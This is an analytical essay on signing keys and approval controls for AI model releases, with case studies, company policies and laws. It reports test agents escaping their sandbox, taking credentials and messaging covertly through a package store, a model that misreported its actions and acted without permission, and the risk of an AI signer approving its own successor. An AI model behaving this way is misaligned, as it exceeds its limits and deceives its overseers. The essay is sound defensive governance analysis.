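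Version 7's gate could have the same flaw. Suppose it downloaded all four roles' public keys from one address and accepted any type of statement signed by any of the roles. Someone who stole only the deployment key could then sign a safety approval that the gate would accept. The developer can prevent this by including the statement's type in the signed text and having the gate accept each type only from the matching role's keys.

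If Microsoft's mail servers had enforced the key's scope, the thief could not have used it to access business and government mailboxes. Consumer mailboxes would still have been exposed, because the key was valid for them.

An enforced retirement date would have made the key useless by 2023. Instead, retirement depended on staff carrying it out, and the key kept working for more than two years after the planned date. Microsoft believes the theft is connected with an intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, although it has no specific evidence for this. If so, the intrusion began just after the key was due to be retired. Had the key been retired on time, the thief might have taken a newer one, so an enforced date might not have prevented the attack.

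It is unclear whether better storage would have prevented the theft, because Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen when the review ended. The company examined 46 hypotheses. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved when the computer fails). It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

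Requiring two people to sign each token would not have been practical here, because an identity system signs tokens automatically whenever people log in.

The way the intrusion was discovered supports keeping independent logs. The State Department noticed it before Microsoft did, on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert its staff had written flagged unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log available only with a more expensive licence, and the Board recommends that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge. Microsoft's identity system had not issued the forged tokens, so they would not have appeared in a log of the tokens it issued. Similarly, a thief who copies version 7's safety key can sign approvals without leaving a trace in the safety team's records, which is another reason for the gate to reject unlogged approvals.

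The outage that ended manual replacement is also relevant to small signing roles. When replacing a key can bring down a service, staff have a good reason to put it off, so the key stays in use longer. A developer with four or more roles should practise replacing each key while nothing is wrong.

### The Grok prompt change, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, including in conversations about other subjects.

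xAI explained the behaviour in a statement on 15 May, which VentureBeat quotes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the previous day, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person got around it.

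This is the clearest public example of an unapproved change that affected a model's alignment. xAI attributed the behaviour to the prompt, and The Decoder reports that the company restored the earlier version. There is no indication that anyone altered the weights. A signature on the weights and a record of how xAI trained them would therefore both have verified correctly throughout.

One person could edit the live prompt without a second person's agreement, so that power was too broad. A server that accepted only prompts with a valid safety approval would have been a stronger barrier than a review rule. How much stronger depends on how the person avoided review. xAI did not explain this in its statement, but the table gives four hypothetical routes. Neowin notes that the company also did not name the person.

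| Possible way around the review | Would a required safety signature have blocked the change? |
|---|---|
| Adding the new text to the code without asking a reviewer | Yes, if the server compares the prompt's digest with the approval |
| Editing the prompt on a running server | Yes, but only if the server repeats the comparison while it runs |
| Getting a colleague to approve the text without reading it | Only if the safety signer reads it more carefully |
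| Using an account that also controls the checking program | No |

A separate artefact key would have helped only if the signed manifest included the prompt, and even then the keyholder might well have signed a short text edit as routine. A deployment key would have helped if every new prompt had needed its own deployment order, but a general order to run "Grok" would also have covered the altered version.

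xAI announced three changes. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could read and comment on each change. It promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also planned a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

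The promised checks address the cause most directly, although it is unclear from xAI's description whether software enforces them. Publishing the prompts on GitHub helps outsiders notice changes made through the normal process, but they can't confirm that the servers use the same text, and an edit made directly on a server would not appear on GitHub. xAI could partly address this by regularly recording the live prompt's digest in a witnessed log. The monitoring team would shorten an incident, but users would already have seen some of the answers.

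xAI had experienced something similar three months earlier. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored certain sources, and the company blamed an unauthorised prompt change by a former OpenAI employee. Whatever xAI did after February, one person could still change the prompt in May.

### Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. AI agents in these tests got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and the company had not intended them to leave the environment.

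Hugging Face stores models for public download, so an intruder who could alter them might affect many users. The findings below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's later technical report.

| What the agents might have reached | Published finding |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and hosted applications | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
| Hugging Face's container images and published packages | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean |
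| Credentials for internal services | The agents obtained several |
| Internal data | The agents obtained a limited amount |
| Private source code | The agents downloaded four repositories |
| Users' credentials | An agent found 14 in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site |
| Signing keys | Hugging Face's disclosure does not list any as stolen |

Hugging Face reports that it verified its own packages, but for public models it reports only that it found no signs of a change, which is reassuring but weaker evidence. It published these findings three days after the intrusion, while it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data.

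The 14 user credentials matter most for release integrity. An account that can write to a model's page can usually replace the model's files, and the site would treat the upload as a normal update. If the publisher's artefact key is separate from its website login, a thief with only the login cannot sign the new files. Users who check the signature would notice the substitution, but users who don't check, or whose model was never signed, would not. The separation would also fail if the same login controlled a program that automatically signed the publisher's files.

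The agents got into Hugging Face by using exposed credentials and flaws in the site's software. A separate signing key for safety approval would not have kept them out, because the attack did not require anyone to approve a model.

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for an internal store of software packages, and in late June agents used it to gain administrator control of the store. This could also have affected releases, because someone who controls a package store may be able to change the software that other jobs download from it. A developer can reduce that risk by giving each job its own limited credential and checking every package against digests that the store's administrators cannot edit.

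OpenAI's staff also had a chance to stop the tests earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led them to an evaluation in which agents were misusing the store, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control and took the store offline. OpenAI added protections over the next day and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

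This sequence fits the rule that restarting should require more approval than stopping. A second person's signature might have delayed the restart, but probably would not have been enough by itself. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been exchanging messages through the store, so a second signer might have approved the restart on the same incomplete information. A better rule would require the restart approval to list every unexplained finding, and would block the restart until someone had dealt with each one, much as Eslamimehr's SAGE does for releases.

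### What failures can show

All these cases are known because something went wrong. Companies rarely publish accounts of attacks that a second signature stopped, or of single keys that were used for ten years without trouble, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often signing systems fail or how much separate keys reduce the rate. An attack that only partly succeeds can show separation working, as apparently happened when Red Hat's distribution service never delivered the altered packages.

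Most of the accounts also come from the organisations that failed. The Microsoft case is better documented because outsiders could question the company. The Board had to ask Microsoft repeatedly about its plans to correct the mistaken explanation. xAI's statement gives too little detail to identify the missing control with confidence.

Attackers also adapt, so it is hard to judge what a different arrangement of keys would have achieved. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The intruder at Fedora spent most of a day preparing to capture one passphrase and might have been willing to do the same for a second. The judgement is most reliable where the attack depended on one missing check. For example, a mail server that refused consumer keys would have rejected the forged business tokens, even if Storm-0558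 had then tried another method.

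## Company policies and laws: who may approve a release

xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and one person got around it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about who may approve a release, but most of their rules also tell staff what to do without making a server refuse. The comparison here counts a control as cryptographic if a computer checks a key or signature before it acts, and as procedural if it depends on people following a rule. A control is unspecified if the developer has not published how it enforces it.

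### Anthropic

Anthropic's most detailed published controls cover access to model weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, the company also requires signed commits (code changes that carry their author's signature), extra reviews of some changes and named teams responsible for critical files.

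These controls make it harder for one person to steal or alter a model, but they do not record that the model passed a safety review. The security standard behind them also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The standard therefore does not claim to protect against the employees who use the two-person system, although that system should still hinder one who acts alone.

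The decision to release is a separate process. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

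The Trust is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). They do not normally approve releases. A release needs approval from both the trustees and the board only when a major part of the case for it is that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

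In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since the two executives normally decide before the board sees the report, an outside reviewer may object to a model that is already in use. Anthropic wants the outside review to come before the board's, but has not yet committed to this.

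Risk reports appear every three to six months and can cover several models, with an extra analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A safety key would instead sign once for each exact configuration. The policy does not require the executives to approve a particular digest.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on risk. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A release gate could use these conditions as grounds for withdrawing an approval. For example, if version 7's approval listed a new kind of jailbreak as a condition, staff would know in advance to withdraw the approval if one appeared.

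OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not specify which releases the group reviews or whether it can block one.

OpenAI has been more explicit about vetoes over training. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desired behaviour. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. Its long-term aim is a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably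 safe to deploy in a given context.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders who run the training should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so the clearest veto in OpenAI's published rules applies before there is a finished model to release.

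If the head of safety is ill, a run that needs their signature has to wait, whereas a run subject only to their veto can continue. A developer that wants a missing response to count as refusal therefore has to appoint deputies who can sign.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on a safety case. Once a model reaches a capability level that the framework treats as critical, general release cannot happen until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The searches for this comparison found no later DeepMind document on release approval, so the company's current practice may differ.

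| Developer | Control | What it governs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Physical security key, with a second person's authorisation and automatic expiry | Access to weights | Cryptographic login; software enforces the second approval |
| Anthropic | Signed commits | Changes to sensitive code | Cryptographic |
| Anthropic | Decision by the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Deployment and development | Procedural |
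| Anthropic | The Trust's approval of outside reviewers | Review of risk reports | Procedural |
| OpenAI | Approval by several people | Access to unreleased weights | Unspecified |
| OpenAI | Safety review before each stage | Internal and public deployment | Procedural |
| OpenAI | Veto for each of several leaders | Frontier reinforcement learning | Procedural, and still a guideline |
| OpenAI | Automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert | Frontier reinforcement learning | Unspecified |
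| Google DeepMind | Governance body's finding on the safety case | General release at critical capability levels | Procedural |

The cryptographic controls in the table protect weights and code, but the decisions to release are all procedural. None of the companies has published a description of a signed release step, though they may have one and keep it private to avoid helping attackers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

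In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

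Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the decision was made in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI has not named a person or committee that formally refused the release, and no published signing key was involved. A safety judgement can therefore hold back a major product without such a key. The table compares five situations with and without a required safety signature. The first resembles what OpenAI has described, and the rest are hypothetical.

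| Situation | Without a safety key | With a safety key |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and safety staff agree to hold the model back | The model stays back | The same |
| An engineer loads the model for customers by mistake | Ordinary access controls have to catch it | The gate refuses to serve it |
| Leaders want to release it over the safety team's objection | They can order the release | They must persuade the signers, replace them or change the gate's policy |
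| Staff train a new model from the same base | Someone has to remember to repeat the review | The new digest has no approval |
| The tests miss the deception | The model goes out | The model goes out with a valid approval |

The third situation is the main argument for a key. Leaders could still overrule the safety team by replacing the signers, but they would have to do so openly and leave a record. The fourth situation matters too, because OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

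The safety role should sign refusals as well as approvals, recording the model's digest and the test results. If it signs only approvals, an auditor who later finds no safety signature for a model cannot tell whether the team rejected it, never looked at it or was still testing it. Each approval should also state which stage it covers, since a model that is unfit for customers may still be acceptable inside a research sandbox.

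### What key holders need

A safety signer who reports to the head of product can expect pressure just before a launch, when a refusal is most disruptive. Safety signers should report to people whose pay and targets do not depend on the launch date. For version 7, they could report to a board committee, although a head of safety could still manage them day to day.

A signer's independence also depends on who can remove them. If the chief executive can dismiss a signer and appoint a more agreeable successor the same day, the safety key delays a release by only a few hours. But the developer must be able to cancel a stolen key within minutes. To allow this while protecting signers' independence, the developer could let security staff cancel any safety key at once, but require the board committee's signature and a week's notice to the remaining signers before appointing a new holder.

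Cancelling two of version 7's three safety keys to remove both objectors does not get the release approved, because the remaining holder cannot approve anything alone. Since two signatures are enough for an approval, the third holder also serves as the deputy. A deputy should read enough of each review to take over, because someone who first sees the evidence on launch day will probably sign whatever the absent colleague would have signed.

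Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers are a useful starting point. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in that organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with Anthropic's staff. Employees who own shares in their company cannot meet that standard, but an internal signer could at least disclose those shares, receive no launch bonus, and take no part in reviewing a model they helped to train.

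The gate opens once two of the three signers approve version 7, even if the third had a good reason to refuse. The third signer should be able to log a signed dissent, which would go to the board automatically but would not block the release. Anthropic already passes internal criticism of its risk reports to the board and the Trust. It also accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

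The developer also needs to practise replacing keys, as Microsoft's outage showed. Twice a year, it could cancel one safety key on a test copy of the gate, issue another, and check that old approvals still verify where they should. The drill should include an unreachable key holder, because a real theft may be discovered while the holder is on a long flight.

Emergency overrides need a review within a few days by people who did not use them. Reviewers should establish why the usual signers were unavailable, what the model did during the override, and whether the setting returned to its approved value. The number of overrides matters as much as the individual cases, because weekly use suggests that staff are using them to release things faster rather than to handle rare emergencies.

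All these duties depend on the policy that lists the keys. Changing that policy should require signatures from the board committee and from a security officer outside the four signing roles, a waiting period, and an entry in a witnessed log. Anthropic recommends similarly strict controls for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. These should restrict every employee's ability to misuse or modify models, including the chief executive's. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

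### Whether an AI agent may hold a key

In 2025 Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. An AI agent could read every test transcript for version 7, which no human signer has time to do, and it would be as attentive on its fortieth review of the day as on its first. If human signers approve requests without reading them, an agent that reads them might well be an improvement.

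Anthropic's policy treats as a risk the possibility that AI systems used inside a developer could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, as well as the evidence about their safety. An AI agent that held the safety key would have the opportunity to do this. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the concern is practical, because it misreports its actions and exceeds its authority, which are the two faults that matter most in a signer.

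A second agent adds less protection than a second person might. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the reviewers are related models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, by the formula given earlier for two stolen keys. These numbers are invented, but models with similar training may have the same blind spots, and so may the candidate under review.

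The four keys carry different risks in an agent's hands.

| Key | Could an agent hold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Preferably not | Hashing and signing files needs an ordinary program, not judgement |
| Provenance | Preferably not | A fixed program can record inputs and outputs without being open to persuasion |
| Safety | No | The agent could approve its own successor, and nobody would answer for the decision |
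| Deployment | Only through a narrow delegation | Moving an approved model between data centres is urgent, limited and reversible |
| Keys to the gate's policy | No | The agent could appoint itself to any role |

An agent could still have a separate key for signing recommendations, which human signers would read as evidence. The developer could also let it pause a release but not approve one. A faulty agent would then delay releases, but people could overrule it through a logged procedure.

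### Who should have the last word

The case for keeping the safety key inside the company is strong. Internal safety staff know the model, can read confidential test results, and can respond at night when a classifier fails. They can examine every release, whereas an outsider may see only a few each year. Anthropic already has an officer whose duties include approving deployment decisions, so a signing key would mostly make that duty enforceable.

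A separate safety key is a weaker check when the company can change the rules that the officer applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with plans for the company and recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Whether or not that is right, an officer with a safety key could have followed company policy correctly in both January and March 2026, even though the policy changed in between.

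Smaller changes can have a similar effect. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its new security standard, Anthropic widened the class of insiders that the standard leaves out. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger the standard addressed, which came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main set of risk rules, as its models approach or cross its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

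Rules for a fast-moving technology have to change. Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 the company found it had finished some evaluations three days late, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. Because a company can change its own rules, an internal key protects against a hurried engineer or a thief but gives little protection against a decision by the company's leaders. It protects better if the approval contains the digest of the policy under which the officer signed, because an auditor can then see which releases passed only under the newer rules.

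Anthropic's arrangement partly separates these powers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. If every change to the gate's policy had to be signed by both the board and the Trust, each with its own key, the two executives could not loosen the gate by themselves. This would also give the Trust a veto, whereas at present it only has a right to be consulted.

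An outside key holder would be independent of the company's sales. In proposals for US lawmakers, Anthropic (2026) writes, "Self-assessment is not enough." It wants qualified evaluators to examine models and publish their own view of the risks, and it sets out options for a government agency that could prohibit deployments. Requiring an outside evaluator's signature for deployment would be the most direct way to enforce such a prohibition, because the release would fail automatically without it.

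In its proposals, Anthropic acknowledges that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and warns that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random. To prevent overreach, the agency might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as an evaluation in which the evaluator had too little access, or might have to go to court. If a regulator held a signing key without such limits, one official could block a release by not signing it.

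Outside approval also takes time. Anthropic gives its outside reviewers 30 days to comment, while less than a month separated the release of GPT-6 Astra from the cancellation of its planned successor. An outsider could sign a few major decisions a year, but would struggle to approve every new system prompt. The outsider also needs evidence it can check. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, but its published values come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to a news report on the proposal. The company does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments should do.

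A company that runs its own gate can also delete the outsider's public key. Cryptography can make the deletion visible, for instance through a witnessed log, but only a contract or a law can penalise it. A stronger arrangement would give the outsider part of the key that decrypts the weights, so that no server could load a new model without the outsider's help. The outsider would then be an attractive target for thieves, and its failure could stop the service. Laws can also change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a draft federal bill from Anthropic appeared to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. If a state regulator held a key, such a law could take away its right to refuse.

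There is a case for letting the deploying organisation make the final decision, because safety depends on where and how people use a model. A hospital that adds version 7 to its records system knows which patients the model affects, which tools it can operate and who will notice a mistake. The developer's reviewers cannot foresee all of this. Under CoSAI's scheme, each consumer already decides whether to run a model, and nobody else can make that decision when anyone can download the weights.

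This position is strongest when a developer weakens its own rules. A hospital with its own gate could keep requiring the safety statement it trusted last year and refuse a release that the developer approved under looser terms. But the hospital can change its own rules too. It may also lack the staff to test for rare and severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, which would mostly harm people other than its patients. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the hospital can only stop sending requests. Where the developer is also the deployer, as with ChatGPT or Claude's own app, this position gives final authority back to the developer.

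The three arrangements protect against different failures, so a developer can use more than one. Internal signers suit routine releases, provided that the board and people outside management control the gate's policy. An outside signature is worth the delay for models above a serious risk threshold and for any change that loosens the policy. The deployer's signature should supplement these rather than replace them, because a customer's willingness to use a model is weak evidence that it is safe for everyone else.

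### What the law requires

Company frameworks came before most of the law. They were a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This may help explain why these rules mostly require developers to write down and follow their own procedures, and do not specify who must sign.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it give the regulator a report on the model's safety before putting the model on the market, use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and keep records for at least ten years. OpenAI assigns oversight under the code to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The company reviews the report on its most capable models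 every six months and updates it if the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties, but the Act does not require an outside audit. OpenAI uses the same document for California and the EU, and the document lists the duties to publish reports on its models and to notify the authorities of critical safety incidents. OpenAI puts its legal department in charge of changes to the document and presents material changes to two boards "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval. It publishes its reasons for a change within 30 days of making it.

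New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The searches did not find the text of any Illinois law on frontier models, so Illinois may have a stricter rule.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that skipped the audit would not be breaking the law.

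On the available evidence, none of these rules requires separate signing keys or a cryptographic signature on a safety decision. A developer can comply by having an executive approve a document by email. But the laws do make keys useful. If a company has told a regulator that it reviews risk before each deployment, a signed approval for the exact model on the server is much better proof that it did so than a policy document and a meeting invitation, and a missing signature would be equally clear evidence against the company.

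Some developers want binding rules to go further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Anthropic wants each large developer to name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework and to certify every year that it has followed the framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Lawmakers could add the missing technical step by requiring the named officer, or someone independent of the launch, to sign the digest of each model the company puts into service.
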